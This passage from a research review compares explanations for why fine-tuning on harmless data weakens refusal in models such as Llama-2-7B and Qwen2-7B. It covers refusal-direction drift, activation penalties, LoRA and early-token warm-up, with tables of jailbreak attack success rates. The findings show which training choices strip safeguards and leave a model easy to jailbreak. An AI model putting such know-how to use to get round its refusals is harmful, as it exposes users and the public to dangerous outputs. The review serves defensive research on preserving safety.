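The fourth-power law also fits Qi and colleagues' results on harmless data poorly. Under the law, damage starts slowly and accelerates, but refusal weakened mostly in the first ten steps and changed little over the next several hundred. If the training path inevitably bent towards the sensitive directions, warm-up should only have delayed the damage, yet the attack success rate was still just 3.8% at the end of training on the summaries. The early updates may have moved along sensitive directions from the start. Springer and colleagues treat that case separately, and in it the damage grows as t². The poor fit is not conclusive, because attack success isn't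 proportional to the loss in the theorem and ten real training steps may already be beyond the period that the theorem covers.

Their main experiment tested a simpler prediction, that fine-tuning does more damage when the finished update has a larger value of ΔᵀFΔ. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, this measure mostly separated harmless datasets from harmful ones, such as risky financial advice and bad medical advice. It did not separate out 100 Alpaca examples selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. It also had no clear relationship with harmfulness under LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Even where the measure worked, it showed that damaging updates reach sensitive directions but did not show that curvature causes this.

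Guo and colleagues also found that sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. The single strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After harmless fine-tuning, sensitivity in the output matrix of the last MLP rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. They interpret the rise for refusals as disruption of a pathway from detecting harm to refusing.

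The rise in sensitivity may instead result from weakened refusal, whatever weakened it. Guo and colleagues calculated sensitivity from the gradients on refusals, and these gradients are larger once the model assigns refusals a low probability. But this doesn't explain why sensitivity kept falling in the middle layers, so the late layers may still have a special role.

Springer and colleagues also disagree with Guo and colleagues about LoRA, arguing that it fails to prevent the drift. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 2.4% after fine-tuning with LoRA and 75.4% after full fine-tuning. LoRA also left the model's MMLU score almost unchanged. After 5,000 examples, the attack success rate with LoRA was 44.8%, so LoRA seems to slow the erosion of safety without stopping it.

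### Holding the refusal direction in place

Du and colleagues tracked the refusal direction during fine-tuning by recomputing it at several points and measuring its cosine similarity with the original direction at every layer. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the direction drifted steadily, with the sharpest change in the first pass through the data. In all three models, the drift was strong in the layers near the output.

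Drift could as easily be a result of weaker refusal as its cause, so Du and colleagues tried to prevent it. For each response token in the training data and each layer, they calculated r · x, the component of the activation x along the original refusal direction r. They then added a penalty for any change in this component, but none for changes perpendicular to r. If the component was 3 before fine-tuning and 1 afterwards, the penalty would be proportional to the difference, 2.

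They tried two schedules, a moderate penalty throughout training and a strong penalty early on followed by ordinary training. The table shows average attack success rates over two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Moderate penalty throughout | Strong penalty early | Strong penalty early, plus safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
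| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

The penalties reduced the drift and the attack success rate with almost no loss of reasoning accuracy, so the refusal direction probably contributes to the erosion. But in Llama-3-8B, the moderate penalty barely helped, and SWAT did better than either penalty without safety examples, with an attack success rate of 31.4%.

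The last column reflects the combined effect of the penalty and 1,000 safety examples. In Llama-2-7B, adding those examples to ordinary fine-tuning reduced the rate to 35.3%, and adding the penalty still made a substantial difference. The examples may also make the penalty more effective, since harmless training data alone can't be used to check whether harmful requests still activate the direction.

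In these experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal most against jailbreaks. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 1.03 to 2.02 on plain AdvBench requests, but from 1.01 to 4.29 on one type of jailbreak. Refusal can therefore look fairly intact on plain requests even after harmless training has made the model much easier to jailbreak.

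Applying the same penalty along a random direction would show how much of the protection is specific to refusal. Any penalty on activations makes the model change less, and a strong early penalty helps much as Qi and colleagues' warm-up does, by slowing the changes when refusal is most at risk.

### Which account predicts the erosion best

All three kinds of restraint have results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data, which allows a rough comparison of attack success rates.

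| What the researchers held in place | Fine-tuning data | Without the restraint | With the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tokens, with warm-up (Qi and colleagues) | Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Refusal direction, mainly early in training (Du and colleagues) | Reasoning and dialogue | 61.2% | 20.5% |
| Safety-critical layers (tested by Du and colleagues) | Reasoning and dialogue | 61.2% | 47.4% |
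| 67% of weight entries (Wei and colleagues) | 100 Alpaca examples | 94% | 89% |

The early-token account does best in this table, but the comparison isn't fair. Fine-tuning on the summaries did much less damage to begin with than fine-tuning on the other data, and warm-up alone would have reduced the rate to 3.8%. The tests also differ. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score, while the other rates come from counting refusal phrases, and Du and colleagues included jailbreaks. Only the second and third rows come from the same experiment, in which restraining the direction protected refusal much better than freezing layers and reduced accuracy less.

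How well a restraint works also depends on where it acts. Many different weight changes can make "Sure" more likely than "I cannot". Restraining the probabilities of the first tokens counters all of these changes, while freezing weights blocks only some. The poor results of freezing are therefore good evidence that freezing critical weights is not an effective safeguard, but only weak evidence that those weights play no role in refusal. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) constrains both weights and activations. This might protect refusal better than either constraint alone, but results from using both together can't show which account is right.

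A fair test would fine-tune copies of one model on the same harmless dataset with the same warm-up, and adjust the restraints until the copies learned the new task equally well. For comparison, it would also restrain random directions, random weights and later tokens.

On present evidence, the early-token account predicts the erosion of refusal slightly better than the others. It correctly predicts that recovery training helps and that gradients are large at the first tokens, even when the data contain no refusals. It also fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a refusal signal survives but compliance scores higher just before the response begins. The refusal direction helps explain the erosion as well, since holding it steady during fine-tuning preserves some of the refusal that ordinary fine-tuning removes.
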